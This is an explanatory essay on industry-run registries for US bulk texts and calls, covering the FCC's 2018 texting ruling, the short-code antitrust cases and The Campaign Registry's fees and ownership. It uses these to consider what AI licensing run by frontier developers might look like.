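# Industry-run registries for bulk texts and calls, and what they suggest about AI licensing run by frontier developers

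## Who controls bulk texts and calls, and why AI licensing raises the same question

Bulk messaging means using software to text or call many phone numbers at once. Pharmacies, schools, banks and political campaigns rely on it, and so do fraudsters. In the United States, carriers, the phone companies that deliver texts and calls to their own subscribers, also largely decide who may send bulk messages. Carriers such as AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon require a business to register before it texts in bulk from ordinary local numbers. An industry board decides which phone companies may digitally sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. Both schemes are incumbent-administered, meaning that the industry's established firms, or a body they fund and control, run them in place of a public authority.

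AI licensing, meaning any scheme that requires permission to build, release or use a capable AI system, raises the same question of control. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models (such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), already choose who may use their own systems and may come to license other people's. Phone companies have run comparable schemes for years.

### The path of a business text

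Suppose a pharmacy wants to text a customer that a prescription is ready. Its software sends the message and the customer's number to a texting company such as Twilio, which lets businesses send texts from their own programs. The texting company usually passes the message to an aggregator, a wholesaler connected to several carriers, which delivers it to the customer's carrier. If the customer's phone is off, the carrier's messaging centre stores the text and forwards it when the phone is back on.

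The industry calls this application-to-person (A2P) messaging, meaning texts that an organisation sends through software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone service, classified texts by behaviour in its *Wireless Messaging Service Declaratory Ruling* (2018), a draft it circulated before a vote. Texts that look like typical human use are person-to-person, and all others are A2P. A volunteer who texts two thousand neighbours by hand may therefore be classed as an A2P sender.

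The pharmacy can choose among many texting companies, but all of them must deliver its texts through the one carrier that serves the customer's number. Telecommunications lawyers call that carrier a terminating access monopolist. The term fits small carriers as well as large ones, because each is the only route to its subscribers' numbers. The pharmacy can avoid the carrier by using an app such as WhatsApp, but only if the customer has installed it.

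Regulators long ago took away most of this power over phone calls. According to *The Secret Life of a Text Message*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, AT&T must accept a call from a T-Mobile subscriber even if the two companies have not agreed on a price. Texts have no such rule, so a carrier can set terms. Texting companies and their allies complained to the FCC that carriers sent texts bound for toll-free numbers through a single vendor, Zipwhip, which would not pass them on until the texting company paid an extra fee. Some alleged that Zipwhip shared the money with the carriers. Many of the complainants had a commercial stake in the dispute, but no clear rule forbade the conduct they described.

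### Consent law, registration and filtering

Consent law, the carriers' registration rules and spam filtering can each stop the pharmacy's text to its customer, which is partly why people often confuse them.

Congress set the consent rules in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). A sender that uses an autodialler (equipment that stores or produces numbers with a random or sequential number generator) needs the recipient's prior express consent before it texts a mobile phone. Consent to advertising texts must be in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). For the prescription reminder, spoken consent is enough. Recipients can sue for damages of $500 to $1,500 per violation, and the law firm Foley & Lardner warned in *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* (2026) that this makes a class action over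 millions of texts very dangerous for the sender. Government enforcement is weaker. The Department of Justice pursued collection in two of the nine cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023.

Courts disagree on how far the TCPA covers texts. On 14 July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a text is not a "telephone call" under the provision that lets people sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules. Months earlier the Ninth Circuit had held that a text is a "call" under the TCPA's separate limits on autodialled messages. WilmerHale advised its clients in *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) that the Seventh Circuit's ruling binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and does not affect state laws.

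The FCC has rewritten its rules on opting out. The law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) reports that, under an order due to take effect on 25 November 2026, a sender may treat a "stop" reply to an informational text as covering only that category of message, and may name a single method for opting out. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that in October the agency was weighing a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls before the midterm elections. Anyone can follow these changes, because the judges published their reasons and the FCC has invited comment on its next round of revisions.

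Carriers require a texting company to register a business with The Campaign Registry, a private firm that keeps the list for them, before the business may text in bulk from ordinary ten-digit numbers. Federal law does not require this registration. For voice service, the FCC does require know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which means verifying who customers are before serving them, but it does not prescribe the steps. For texts, the Congressional Research Service describes vetting senders as an industry practice, which the FCC has encouraged but not required.

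Carriers' spam filters scan messages as they pass through the network and block large volumes of unwanted messages and texts that may do harm. Carriers mostly choose their own filtering methods, but in 2023 the FCC set a federal minimum by ordering them to block texts from numbers that should never send any, such as unassigned ones. The order does not cover iMessage, WhatsApp or Rich Communication Services (RCS), the intended successor to ordinary texting.

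So even with its customer's consent, the pharmacy may fail to get through because it has not registered. If it does register, its reminders may still trip a filter, because a thousand near-identical texts resemble spam. A fraudster may register successfully and break federal law with every text.

### The FCC's 2018 decision on texting

Carriers are free to refuse texts because of how texting is classified under the Communications Act, which distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. Its provider is a common carrier and must connect traffic on reasonable terms. An information service lets users store, transform, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has little power over it.

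The dispute over texting began in 2007, when Verizon refused to carry texts that the abortion-rights group NARAL Pro-Choice America wanted to send to people who had signed up for them. Verizon soon reversed its decision, but the advocacy group Public Knowledge and others asked the FCC that December to declare texting a telecommunications service, which would have made such a refusal illegal. Twilio filed a similar petition in 2015. In December 2018 the FCC rejected both petitions by three votes to one.

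The FCC's *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019) explains why the Commission classified texting as an information service. A carrier stores a text until the phone can receive it, the user can retrieve it later, and the network may split a long message or compress a photo on the way. The Commission concluded that these features make texting similar to email, which it had already classified as an information service. Twilio had objected that the FCC already treated a text as a "call" under the TCPA. The Commission answered that the word "call" in consent law determines what telemarketers must do and does not affect how a carrier's service is classified.

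The FCC's policy argument was that common-carrier duties would give texting the same spam problem as phone calls. The agency generally treats blocking calls as unlawful outside defined exceptions, and Americans had received about 30 billion robocalls in 2017. It saw little danger to wanted messages, because a carrier that failed to deliver them would lose customers to rivals or messaging apps, and it pointed to antitrust law and the Federal Trade Commission to address any misconduct. Commissioner Carr added in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* that the ruling merely confirmed existing practice and treated texts the same way as WhatsApp and iMessage.

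Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, the lone dissenter, replied that "your carrier now has the legal right to block your text messages" and to censor their content, RCR Wireless reported. The FCC could probably have imposed common-carrier status and still let carriers block spam, so the ruling gave them no new authority to do so, according to CommLawBlog's *Possible Ramifications for TCPA After FCC Reclassification of Text Messages* (2019). If so, the carriers gained protection from future limits on blocking texts for other reasons. AT&T and the carriers' trade association, CTIA, then urged the FCC to keep the ruling when it was asked to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Carriers Urge FCC To Let Stand Ruling That Allows Text Blocking*.

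The FCC's reliance on competition is the weakest part of its case. Recipients can switch carriers, but they often have no way of knowing that a text failed to arrive. The pharmacy knows, or may find out, but it cannot choose its customer's carrier. The *Columbia Law Review* essay adds that competition among apps does not improve the delivery of texts between networks, where a few intermediaries handle most traffic. A server at one of them, Syniverse, failed on 14 February 2019, and the company did not release the more than 168,000 texts stuck there until that November. According to the essay, the FCC did not investigate, and its own ruling had left it without the power to do so.

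The prediction about spam was no more accurate. According to the Congressional Research Service, automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, even though carriers had kept all the freedom to block texts that they asked for. Common-carrier duties might have made the problem worse, but the freedom to block was plainly not enough to keep texting free of spam.

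The classification was still in effect when the FCC issued its 2023 blocking order. A new challenge might go differently, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges may no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because a statute is ambiguous.

### Why AI raises the same question

Most users reach a frontier model through its developer's servers, which is called API access. The developer can refuse a customer, ask for proof of identity, cap the volume of use or watch for misuse, much as a carrier can with a sender. Few people would object in principle to a developer controlling its own product this way. Whether frontier developers, or a body they fund, should decide if other companies may build, release or use capable models is a harder question.

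Carriers already hold that position in texting. They want to keep spam away from their subscribers, who would otherwise complain or stop reading texts, but they also sell messaging to businesses. In 2019 the four largest formed a joint venture to introduce RCS, and its general manager spoke of serving businesses that want to chat directly with consumers, which is the market texting companies depend on. A frontier developer that licensed smaller developers would likewise have a sincere interest in safety and a commercial interest in having fewer rivals, and outsiders would struggle to tell which interest had led it to refuse a license.

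One large difference is that a single AI developer's refusal is weaker than a carrier's. A sender whom T-Mobile refuses has no other way to text T-Mobile's subscribers, but a person whom one AI developer refuses can try another, or run a model whose weights anyone can download. A licensing scheme that developers ran jointly, or one backed by law, would close part of that gap.

### Three measures and four questions

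A licensing scheme of either kind has to justify itself by its results on abuse, entry burden and false blocking. Abuse is the fraud, spam or other harmful use that still gets through. Entry burden is the fees, delay and paperwork that a sender, phone company or developer faces before it may operate. False blocking is when legitimate messages, calls or users are stopped, slowed or wrongly labelled abusive. It is the hardest of the three to count, because people complain about spam they receive but may not miss a legitimate text that was blocked without notice.

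Control should be considered separately from performance, because a scheme can work well and still give a competitor power over its members. Control depends on who writes the rules, who decides individual cases, who pays, and who hears appeals. Under consent law, Congress and the FCC write the rules, courts and agencies decide cases, taxpayers and litigants pay, and higher courts hear appeals. In a scheme run by incumbents, one group of companies may fill all four roles.

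If unwanted texts fall in the year after a registry opens, the registry may be the cause, but volumes also rise and fall without any change in the rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that robocall numbers often drop after a new countermeasure and then rebound as callers find a way around it, for instance by using new numbers, so one year of lower volumes is weak evidence that a registry works. Industries also tend to tighten controls when abuse is at its worst, and a peak usually recedes somewhat by itself. Other measures, such as a prosecution, a better filter or a federal blocking order, often arrive at the same time.

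Abuse may also have moved from controlled channels to less controlled ones, an effect called displacement. The surge in automated texts after 2021 may be an example, since phone companies were then introducing digital signatures for calls and no equivalent existed for texts. Spam texts might have increased in those years anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing abuse on the registered channel with abuse on a channel outside the registry, or on a carrier that adopted the same rule later, using figures from someone other than the companies that run the scheme.

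## Short codes and the antitrust suit against the carriers

Carriers set up their first registry for bulk texts in 2003, years before they began registering businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The registry covers short codes, which are five- or six-digit numbers that organisations lease to text many people at once and receive replies. The national carriers built the system with CTIA, their trade association, according to Wiley Rein (2013), a law firm that has represented Verizon. The industry calls the numbers "common" short codes because one code reaches the subscribers of every participating carrier.

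### Leasing a code

The carriers appointed CTIA to administer the codes, and CTIA licensed the company Neustar to lease them out. In *In re A2P SMS Antitrust Litigation*, federal judge Alison Nathan (2013) described the contract that every applicant had to sign on Neustar's website. Neustar and CTIA could change its terms at any time. Applicants agreed that Neustar could pass their details to the carriers, accepted that carriers might restrict the code if it broke the usage policy, and promised to protect them from legal claims.

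After leasing a code, a sender still had to connect to the carriers and get each one to accept its campaign. Only a few lessees could connect directly, and the rest had to pay an aggregator. In the process that RCR Wireless (2007) described, carriers received a list of applicants and typically approved them. Once a campaign was running, WMC Global, a CTIA contractor, checked its advertisements and other content against CTIA's standards. A sender that broke those standards could face fees, suspension by one carrier or the loss of its code everywhere.

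The best available price figures come from a texting company's 2012 complaint, as summarised by Courthouse News. Neustar charged $500 a month for a randomly assigned code and $1,000 for one the customer chose, while a ten-digit number cost $1 a month or less. A content review could cost up to $2,700 and did not guarantee that carriers would deliver the texts. A clinic would therefore have paid at least $6,000 a year for a code before sending any reminders. According to the complaint, Neustar took in about $15 million a year from random codes and $20 million from chosen ones. At the stated prices, that equals roughly 4,200 codes leased all year, in a country with millions of businesses.

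### Verizon's refusal of NARAL

NARAL's 2007 dispute with Verizon, which led to the first of the petitions the FCC rejected in 2018, was over a short code. The abortion-rights group had asked the carriers to accept one so that its supporters could sign up for text alerts. Other leading carriers agreed, Fox News reported, but Verizon refused. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Can you hear us now?* (2007) quoted Verizon's explanation that it barred groups whose agenda or content "may be seen as controversial or unsavory to any of our users". Only people who had asked for the alerts would have received them, so the refusal did nothing to protect subscribers from spam.

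NARAL took its complaint to the *New York Times*, which published the story online on the evening of 26 September. A Verizon spokesman first said that the company's content code prohibited mass texts about abortion but was under review. Verizon reversed the decision the next morning, according to ABC News' *Verizon Reverses Decision to Block Text Messages*. The spokesman then blamed "an incorrect interpretation of a dusty internal policy", which Verizon had written before spam filters were adequate, according to Catholic News Agency (2007).

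The policy may well have begun as a precaution against spam, but Verizon's staff used it to reject a lawful political group. Verizon reversed the decision within a day because a national newspaper had taken an interest, and no regulator, court or appeal panel was involved. A small business with a less newsworthy complaint could not have counted on that attention. By the time of Nathan's ruling, the contract required disputes over refused codes to go to private arbitration in Loudoun County, Virginia.

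### The case against the short-code system

On 5 April 2012 Club Texting, a New York company that sells text marketing, filed a class action in federal court in Manhattan. Two other texting companies, iSpeedbuy and TextPower, brought similar claims, and the court combined the cases. The three sought to represent thousands of organisations that had leased short codes since April 2008. They sued CTIA, WMC Global, ten aggregators and five of the six largest carriers.

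The plaintiffs alleged that the carriers had used CTIA to replace a cheap product with an expensive one. CTIA's guidelines limited how many texts a sender could send from a ten-digit number, and the carriers allegedly blocked bulk texts from such numbers. Senders then had to lease short codes, which only Neustar could supply, at rates that had not changed since 2003. They also had to pay aggregators for connections and for each message, and the aggregators allegedly shared that money with the carriers. The plaintiffs put the system's revenue at $2.3 billion a year. Neustar's leases brought in about $35 million of that, so if the figures are right, senders paid far more for delivery than for the codes.

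The plaintiffs sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. In two claims under section 1, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, they challenged the block on ten-digit numbers and the fees. In a third, under section 2, they alleged a conspiracy to monopolise. As evidence that the carriers acted together, they noted that the chief executives of all five sat on CTIA's board. They alleged that the defendants had formed an "extra-governmental agency" that wrote rules for commerce and punished offenders by cutting off their access.

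Some of the facts would have helped the carriers. Nathan recorded that some businesses sent bulk texts from ten-digit numbers, so any block was incomplete. WMC Global said that it had issued 228 violation notices to the three plaintiffs, which the defendants could have used to justify the audits. Constantine Cannon's *Mobile Phone Companies Ask Court To Hang Up On Texters* reported that the defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. They also argued that the claims belonged in arbitration because every lessee had signed a contract with an arbitration clause.

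### The order of September 2013

On 16 September 2013 Nathan accepted the arbitration argument and put the case on hold without ruling on the motions to dismiss. The carriers' argument was harder to make because they had not signed the contract, which was between Neustar and each lessee. The plaintiffs had not sued Neustar, and their lawyer admitted that this was partly because the arbitration clause might apply to it.

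Nathan relied on equitable estoppel, a doctrine that lets an outsider hold a company to an arbitration clause it has signed if the dispute is bound up with the contract and the outsider has a close relationship with the signatory. The contract named CTIA more than twenty times and the carriers eighteen times. The plaintiffs themselves had described Neustar, CTIA and the carriers as partners in one scheme that operated through that contract, which strengthened the carriers' right to arbitration.

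The plaintiffs replied that the carriers should not be able to rely on a doctrine of fairness because of their own wrongdoing. Nathan held that only misconduct connected with the arbitration clause could prevent them from doing so. Otherwise, she reasoned, any plaintiff could escape arbitration by accusing the defendant of wrongdoing. The plaintiffs also argued that the clause covered only claims under Virginia law, because it told arbitrators to apply that law. She found the wording ambiguous at best, and courts resolve such ambiguity in favour of arbitration.

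Their last argument was that arbitration would cost too much. TextPower's chief executive said the company could not and would not pay about $40,000 in filing fees and arbitrators' costs. But three months earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* that a ban on class arbitration is enforceable even when proving a claim individually would cost more than the claim could recover. The Court left open a possible exception for fees so high that they put arbitration out of reach. Nathan thought $40,000 did not qualify, since the antitrust laws triple a winner's damages and Club Texting had never said it could not pay. She did not count expert evidence on markets and prices, which is usually the largest expense in an antitrust case, but *American Express* required courts to disregard that expense.

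### What happened afterwards

In January 2014 the three companies asked the American Arbitration Association for a class arbitration on behalf of all lessees, although they had earlier told the court that the contract ruled one out. The carriers, who had wanted arbitration, went back to court to have it limited to individual claims. Nathan (2014), in *In re A2P SMS Antitrust Litigation*, held on 29 May that the arbitrator should decide whether a class could proceed. She excused the plaintiffs' change of position because the Supreme Court had changed the law during the case. She also corrected a footnote in her 2013 opinion that had overstated the obstacles to class arbitration.

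The carriers appealed and asked Nathan to suspend her order in the meantime. She refused in August 2014, reasoning that at worst they would waste some money on legal costs. The plaintiffs had described themselves as "three small firms" for whom more delay might be fatal. Law360's *In re A2P SMS Antitrust Litigation*, a chronology of the case, ends with her refusal. A later order of the Southern District of New York recounts the earlier decisions as background to another motion by the defendants.

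More than two years after the first complaint, the court had decided only that the dispute belonged in arbitration and that the arbitrator would determine whether the arbitration could cover a class. It had not decided whether the carriers agreed to block ten-digit numbers, whether the fees were inflated or whether the need to control spam justified the system. Because the proceedings dealt almost entirely with arbitration, the carriers never had to show how much spam their reviews and audits had stopped. They later opened ten-digit numbers to registered businesses through 10DLC, a cheaper successor to short codes.

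### The price-fixing case over consumer texts

A separate antitrust case against four of the same carriers, *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, did reach the evidence stage in federal court in Chicago. The plaintiffs were consumers who paid for each text they sent or received. They sued in 2008, just after the chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee wrote to the carriers about their prices.

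The price history in the *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2010) looks suspicious. In late 2003 T-Mobile charged five cents a text and Cingular, later part of AT&T, charged ten, while Verizon charged two cents for incoming texts and ten for outgoing ones. By the end of 2006 all charged ten cents. Sprint then raised its price to fifteen and its rivals followed within two quarters, and the same thing happened at twenty cents in 2007 and 2008. Over those years the cost of transmitting a text fell by 65 percent. The carriers' executives also met in a CTIA leadership council whose stated aim was "co-opetition".

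In December 2010 the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court let the case proceed to evidence-gathering. Courthouse News' *Cell Providers Fail to Dismiss Antitrust Case* reported that Judge Richard Posner called the pricing anomalous, since falling costs should tempt a seller to cut its price to win customers from rivals. Three years of document requests and testimony followed. In May 2014 the trial judge ruled for the carriers without a trial, finding no credible direct or circumstantial evidence of collusion, according to Cozen O'Connor.

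On appeal, the consumers relied on emails they considered decisive, in which an employee of one carrier seemed to admit collusion. They also argued that no carrier would have risked a price rise without an assurance that the others would follow, and that CTIA had organised the exchange of information, JD Supra reported. Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, was not persuaded, because the evidence was equally consistent with a conspiracy and with carriers watching one another's prices and copying them, according to the summary in Justia's *Aircraft Check Servs. Co. v. Verizon Wireless* (2015). Lawyers call such copying tacit collusion, and it is legal because, as Posner wrote in a passage quoted by FindLaw, "Collusion is illegal only when based on agreement."

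According to the consumers' complaint, Nextel raised its price to fifteen cents in late 2003, none of its rivals followed, and by early 2005 the price was back at ten. The consumers argued that this failure gave the carriers a motive to conspire. But it also shows that a carrier could raise its price alone and lower it again if the others did not copy the increase, which makes the later increases easier to explain without an agreement. The antitrust suit that chatbot subscribers filed against several AI companies in September 2026 also depends on whether similar public positions amount to an agreement.

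### Why a shared registry is hard to challenge

The short-code plaintiffs had less need for direct evidence of an agreement, because the carriers had openly appointed CTIA, CTIA had openly licensed Neustar, and the rules were in a contract that every lessee signed. Proving that the arrangement was unreasonable would have been harder. A number that works on every network requires some cooperation, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such a joint arrangement against the harm to competition. The carriers could have argued that none of them could offer common codes alone and that reviews kept spam off the network. The plaintiffs could have given the good answer that carriers can share a numbering system without a single lessor, uniform prices or limits on cheaper numbers. But to win with it, they would have needed expensive evidence about what senders would have paid otherwise.

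Few users of a registry can afford an antitrust case against national carriers. If Club Texting held all nine of its codes at once, it paid between $54,000 and $108,000 a year in leases, which is a lot for a small firm but much less than such a case costs. A class action would have spread the expense over thousands of lessees, but the registry's contract required arbitration and left it unclear whether lessees could arbitrate as a class. Lessees also depended on the companies they would be suing to deliver their texts.

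The claims may have been weak, and two cases are too few to show that such a suit can't succeed. But the terms of the short-code contract mattered a great deal, and the industry wrote them. If the FCC had leased the codes itself, a sender it refused could have asked a court to review the decision, and the agency would have had to defend its reasons in public.

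## How The Campaign Registry licenses business texting, and what it costs

Any business that wants to use 10DLC ("10-digit long code") must register with The Campaign Registry (TCR), which now belongs to Tata Communications, an Indian telecoms group. Registration resembles a license, though nobody involved calls it one. A business applies, pays and receives a quota, and it can lose its access if it breaks the rules.

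A texting company that registers businesses with The Campaign Registry (TCR), which TCR calls a campaign service provider, pays $200 to open its account (Cardoso, 2025). The fee is listed in *TCR Fees and Pricing*, the registry's price list, which TCR last updated in January 2026.

### From application to approval

A hair salon that wants to text appointment reminders first registers as a "brand" by giving the texting company its legal name, address and tax number. According to Tychron's *10DLC Use Case Selection Guide* (2022), TCR compares these details with several databases and marks the brand as verified or unverified. The check costs $4.50. If it fails, perhaps because the tax records still show an old name, the salon can correct its details for another $4.50 or appeal with supporting documents for $11. A sole proprietor without a tax number confirms their identity with a one-time passcode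 instead.

The check confirms that a business exists, which is easier than confirming that the applicant works for it. An impostor could copy a real company's details, which are especially easy to find for publicly traded companies. That is probably why TCR makes public companies pass another check, which costs $12.50 per attempt, before they can create campaigns.

A brand that plans to send many texts also needs a vetting score. Two outside firms, Aegis and WMC Global, sell the standard vetting for $41.50. The firm scores the brand from 0 to 100 and explains what lowered the score. A small sender such as a salon can do without one. Twilio's *What pricing and fees are associated with the A2P 10DLC service?* lists a $4.50 registration without vetting for brands that send fewer than 6,000 texts a day, and a $46 registration with vetting for larger senders.

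Twilio calls the result a "trust score". According to its *Increased MMS rate limits for A2P 10DLC Phone Numbers in the U.S* (2026), the score depends on the quality and completeness of the customer's registration. If so, a fraudster with careful paperwork could outscore an honest firm with patchy records, regardless of whether either had sent spam.

The salon then registers a "campaign", which is a stream of texts with a stated purpose. It chooses from 27 types on TCR's list, describes what it will send, supplies sample messages and explains how customers agreed to receive its texts. Since February 2026 it has also had to supply public links to a privacy policy and terms of service, according to Twilio's *U.S. A2P 10DLC Campaign Registration* (2026). A salon that takes bookings by phone may not have either document. Political senders need an extra identity check, which costs $66 to $96 a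 year according to Twilio's *A2P 10DLC Brand Registration*.

The texting company reviews the campaign and usually passes it to a partner aggregator for another review. The carriers charge $15 for each review. Telnyx's *10DLC Fees and Charges* warns that Telnyx staff may submit a campaign several times unless the customer asks them not to. Each carrier can still refuse the campaign on its own network or suspend it later. After approval, the salon attaches its phone number to the campaign and can start texting.

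### Where the carriers' rules differ

A single registration covers all the main networks, but each carrier sets its own prices and limits. Texting companies pass the carriers' surcharges on to senders. The table shows the surcharge per text, in cents, from the current list of Bandwidth, a texting company. AT&T's earlier rate comes from Telnyx.

| | AT&T | T-Mobile | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered text, before the 2026 rise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
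| Registered text, now | 0.35 (from 1 April) | 0.45 (from 19 January) | 0.45 (from 1 May) |
| Unregistered text | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reply from a customer | 0.35 | 0.25 | none |

The limits on volume differ more than the prices. T-Mobile caps the number of texts a brand may send to its subscribers each day, and the cap has ranged from 2,000 for the lowest vetting scores to 200,000 for scores of 75 or more. A brand needs a special review to exceed 200,000. T-Mobile set a $5,000 fee for the review, though Telnyx lists the fee as waived for now. AT&T limits how fast each campaign may send. Tychron's 2022 guide put the limit for low-volume campaigns at six texts a minute, which would be ample for the salon. A school using such a campaign to tell 2,000 parents about a closure would need almost two hours to reach the AT&T subscribers if they made up a third of the list. Verizon has not published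 a comparable cap for ordinary texts.

Picture messages have separate sending limits. Until March 2026, Twilio allowed each account to send one a second. A brand with a score of 75 or more can now send up to 40 a second to each of the three carriers.

T-Mobile also fines texting companies, which pass the fines on to the sender. Telnyx lists fines of $2,000 for phishing and similar fraud, and $1,000 for evading the rules, for instance by spreading one campaign across many numbers to avoid detection. From the third notice about the same content provider, each violation of T-Mobile's code of conduct costs $10,000. Subjects that can count as violations include sex, hate, alcohol, firearms, tobacco and cannabis. T-Mobile requires content to be legal in all 50 states, so a cannabis shop with a state license can be fined for texting customers who asked to hear from it. These content rules are closer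 to the policy that Verizon applied to NARAL than to a defence against fraud.

### From a surcharge to a block

TCR's monthly campaign fees began on 1 February 2021, according to Apeiron's *A2P 10DLC Additional Surcharges & Fees*. Registration was optional for the next two and a half years, but unregistered texts cost more, and Twilio told its customers that registered ones would go out faster and face less filtering.

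The carriers introduced the $15 campaign review in January 2023, according to *How Much Will It Cost for the Registration?*, a help page from Textr, a small texting company. Another fee was due to start in February 2023 for campaigns that had no phone number and sent nothing for 60 days, according to Deutsche Telekom, T-Mobile's parent company. The fee gave texting companies a reason to remove unused registrations.

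In July 2023 Twilio started blocking a growing share of unregistered texts, and after 31 August it blocked all of them, according to its *A2P 10DLC registration overview*. Twilio still charged its usual rate for blocked messages and refused to extend the deadline for customers still registering. That deadline applied only to Twilio. AT&T and T-Mobile set their current surcharges for unregistered texts in late 2024, which suggests that some were still arriving through other companies.

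TCR raised several of its own prices in August 2025. Brand registration went from $4 to $4.50, a standard vet from $40 to $41.50 and an appeal from $10 to $11. The carriers' increases in 2026 mattered far more to large senders. T-Mobile first announced that it would raise its charge for sending a text by half and drop its charge for replies, according to Bandwidth. It then revised the plan and kept a reply charge. Twilio complained in *T-Mobile Messaging Carrier Fee Changes (January 2026)* that the increase "lacks consideration for brands" that text at scale. Twilio sells texts, so it benefits from low carrier fees, but its customers could avoid the increase only by texting fewer T-Mobile subscribers.

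On 21 May 2026, Twilio also stopped warning customers when they had used 50 or 70 percent of T-Mobile's daily cap, according to Twilio's *T-Mobile A2P 10DLC Daily Limit Warning Error Codes 30025, 30026, and 30027* (2026). Customers now get an error only when they reach the cap.

### What a salon and a retailer pay

Suppose the salon sends 500 texts a month and a national retailer sends 5 million. The salon pays $4.50 for the unvetted low-volume registration and $1.50 a month for a low-volume campaign. The retailer pays $46 for the vetted registration and $10 a month for a standard campaign. Both pay $15 for one campaign review. If their customers are split evenly among the three carriers, the carrier surcharge averages about 0.417 cents per text. The first-year cost per text is the one-time fees plus twelve monthly fees, divided by the number of texts sent that year, plus the surcharge.

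| | Salon | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the first year | 6,000 | 60 million |
| One-time fees | $19.50 | $61 |
| Monthly fees over twelve months | $18 | $120 |
| Registration cost per text | 0.625 cents | 0.0003 cents |
| Carrier surcharge per text | 0.417 cents | 0.417 cents |
| **First-year cost per text** | **1.04 cents** | **0.42 cents** |
| First-year total | $62.50 | $250,181 |

The salon pays two and a half times as much per text as the retailer, but its whole bill is $62.50, a small expense for most salons. By comparison, a short code cost at least $6,000 a year in 2012. In the second year the salon has no one-time fees, so it pays about 0.72 cents a text.

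These totals exclude the texting company's own charge for each message and some small fees, such as the two cents a month per phone number that Convey passes on. They also apply only to short texts, because carriers bill a long message as several.

The salon's cost depends heavily on whether it fills in the forms correctly. Each extra review adds $15, or a quarter of a cent per text. If the salon bought the vetted registration and a standard campaign by mistake, it would pay about 3.4 cents a text, more than three times the cheaper rate. The same mistakes would add a negligible amount to the retailer's cost per text.

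Almost all of the retailer's bill goes to the carriers, and less than a tenth of one percent goes to registration and review. The three surcharge increases in 2026 raised its yearly cost from about $200,000 to $250,000. A high vetting score is worth much more to the retailer than the $41.50 it costs. If it sent each week's texts on a single day, about 385,000 would go to T-Mobile subscribers, nearly twice the daily number that even the best score allows without a special review.

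### Delays and rejections

The organisations that run the scheme publish their prices in far more detail than their results. TCR's price list has separate charges for failed vets ($5 for a standard one), resubmissions and appeals, but no figures on how often any of these happen. The best public indication of delays is a sales claim by Twilio (2026), which announced in March that it had direct 10DLC links to all three carriers and that customers could now start "in days, not weeks". This implies that waits of weeks had been common.

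Without rejection rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews mainly stop fraudsters or reject small firms that fill in the forms badly. The fees give some cause for concern, since Apeiron's list shows that even a rejected campaign owed its first three months of fees. The salon's texts earn the carriers about $25 a year in surcharges, so a single $15 repeat review brings in more than half as much as a year of its business. The carriers have a strong financial reason to approve the retailer quickly, but much less reason to make the process easy for the salon.

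### Who owns the registry

TCR began as a subsidiary of Kaleyra, a bulk-texting company founded in Italy and listed in New York. A struggle over TCR's ownership began in 2022, according to Commsrisk's *Top Lawyer Says Indian Takeover of US Anti-Spam SMS Registry Is Threat*. Frederick Joyce, an American telecoms lawyer, led a group associated with one of TCR's founders that tried to buy the registry. Kaleyra's board rejected the offers as hostile. The company then publicly accused Joyce and an associate of trying to force a sale at a below-market price, or even of trying to damage Kaleyra for their own gain.

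In June 2023 Tata Communications agreed to buy Kaleyra. Joyce wrote to the *Washington Post* that a company in India would soon decide which commercial and political texts could reach Americans. Other critics urged the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, to block the deal. Eric Priezkalns, who runs Commsrisk, found the nationality argument the least persuasive part of Joyce's case. Joyce had not named the investors behind his own bid, and they might have bought TCR cheaply if the government had excluded foreign buyers. Tata Communications completed the purchase that October for about $100 million in cash and took on Kaleyra's debts.

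The registry has been lucrative. Tata Communications' *Outcome of Board Meeting held on April 22, 2026* (2026) reports that TCR's revenue rose 29 percent to ₹844.30 crore (roughly $95 million) in the year to March 2026, nearly as much as the cash price of its entire parent company. About half of that revenue was profit before interest and tax, down from 68 percent the year before. TCR brought in 3 percent of the group's revenue and 21 percent of its combined segment profit. One would expect such margins from a business whose customers have no alternative, although a database that is cheap to run could also produce them.

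TCR remains in the group. In October 2026 Tata's board approved transferring its entire Kaleyra holding to a Dutch subsidiary that it also owns outright, according to Free Press Journal's *Tata Communications' Consolidated Profit Rises 83%, Revenue Up 9.6% Year-On-Year*.

The more serious objection to this arrangement applies to an owner of any nationality. Kaleyra, which owns the registry, also sells bulk texting, so it competes with the texting companies that must use TCR. To register a customer, a texting company must tell TCR who the customer is and what the customer plans to send. Quayle (2024), in *Tata Communications / Kaleyra are at it again, using the TCR mailing*, published a sales email that a Tata and Kaleyra employee sent to one of these companies. "We also own the 10DLC Campaign Registry," the employee wrote, before offering to carry the company's traffic to the carriers. Quayle,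 an industry commentator and a persistent critic of TCR, alleges that the sender took the address from the registry's mailing list. The email does not prove that, but it shows a salesperson using ownership of the registry to seek business from companies that have to use it.

### Who controls it

Registration is required by the carriers, not by law, so the carriers had no duty to invite competing bids or explain why they chose TCR. TCR is a borderline case of an incumbent-administered body, because the carriers do not own it but its power comes from their willingness to block or surcharge unregistered texts. If they stopped doing so, TCR would have little to sell.

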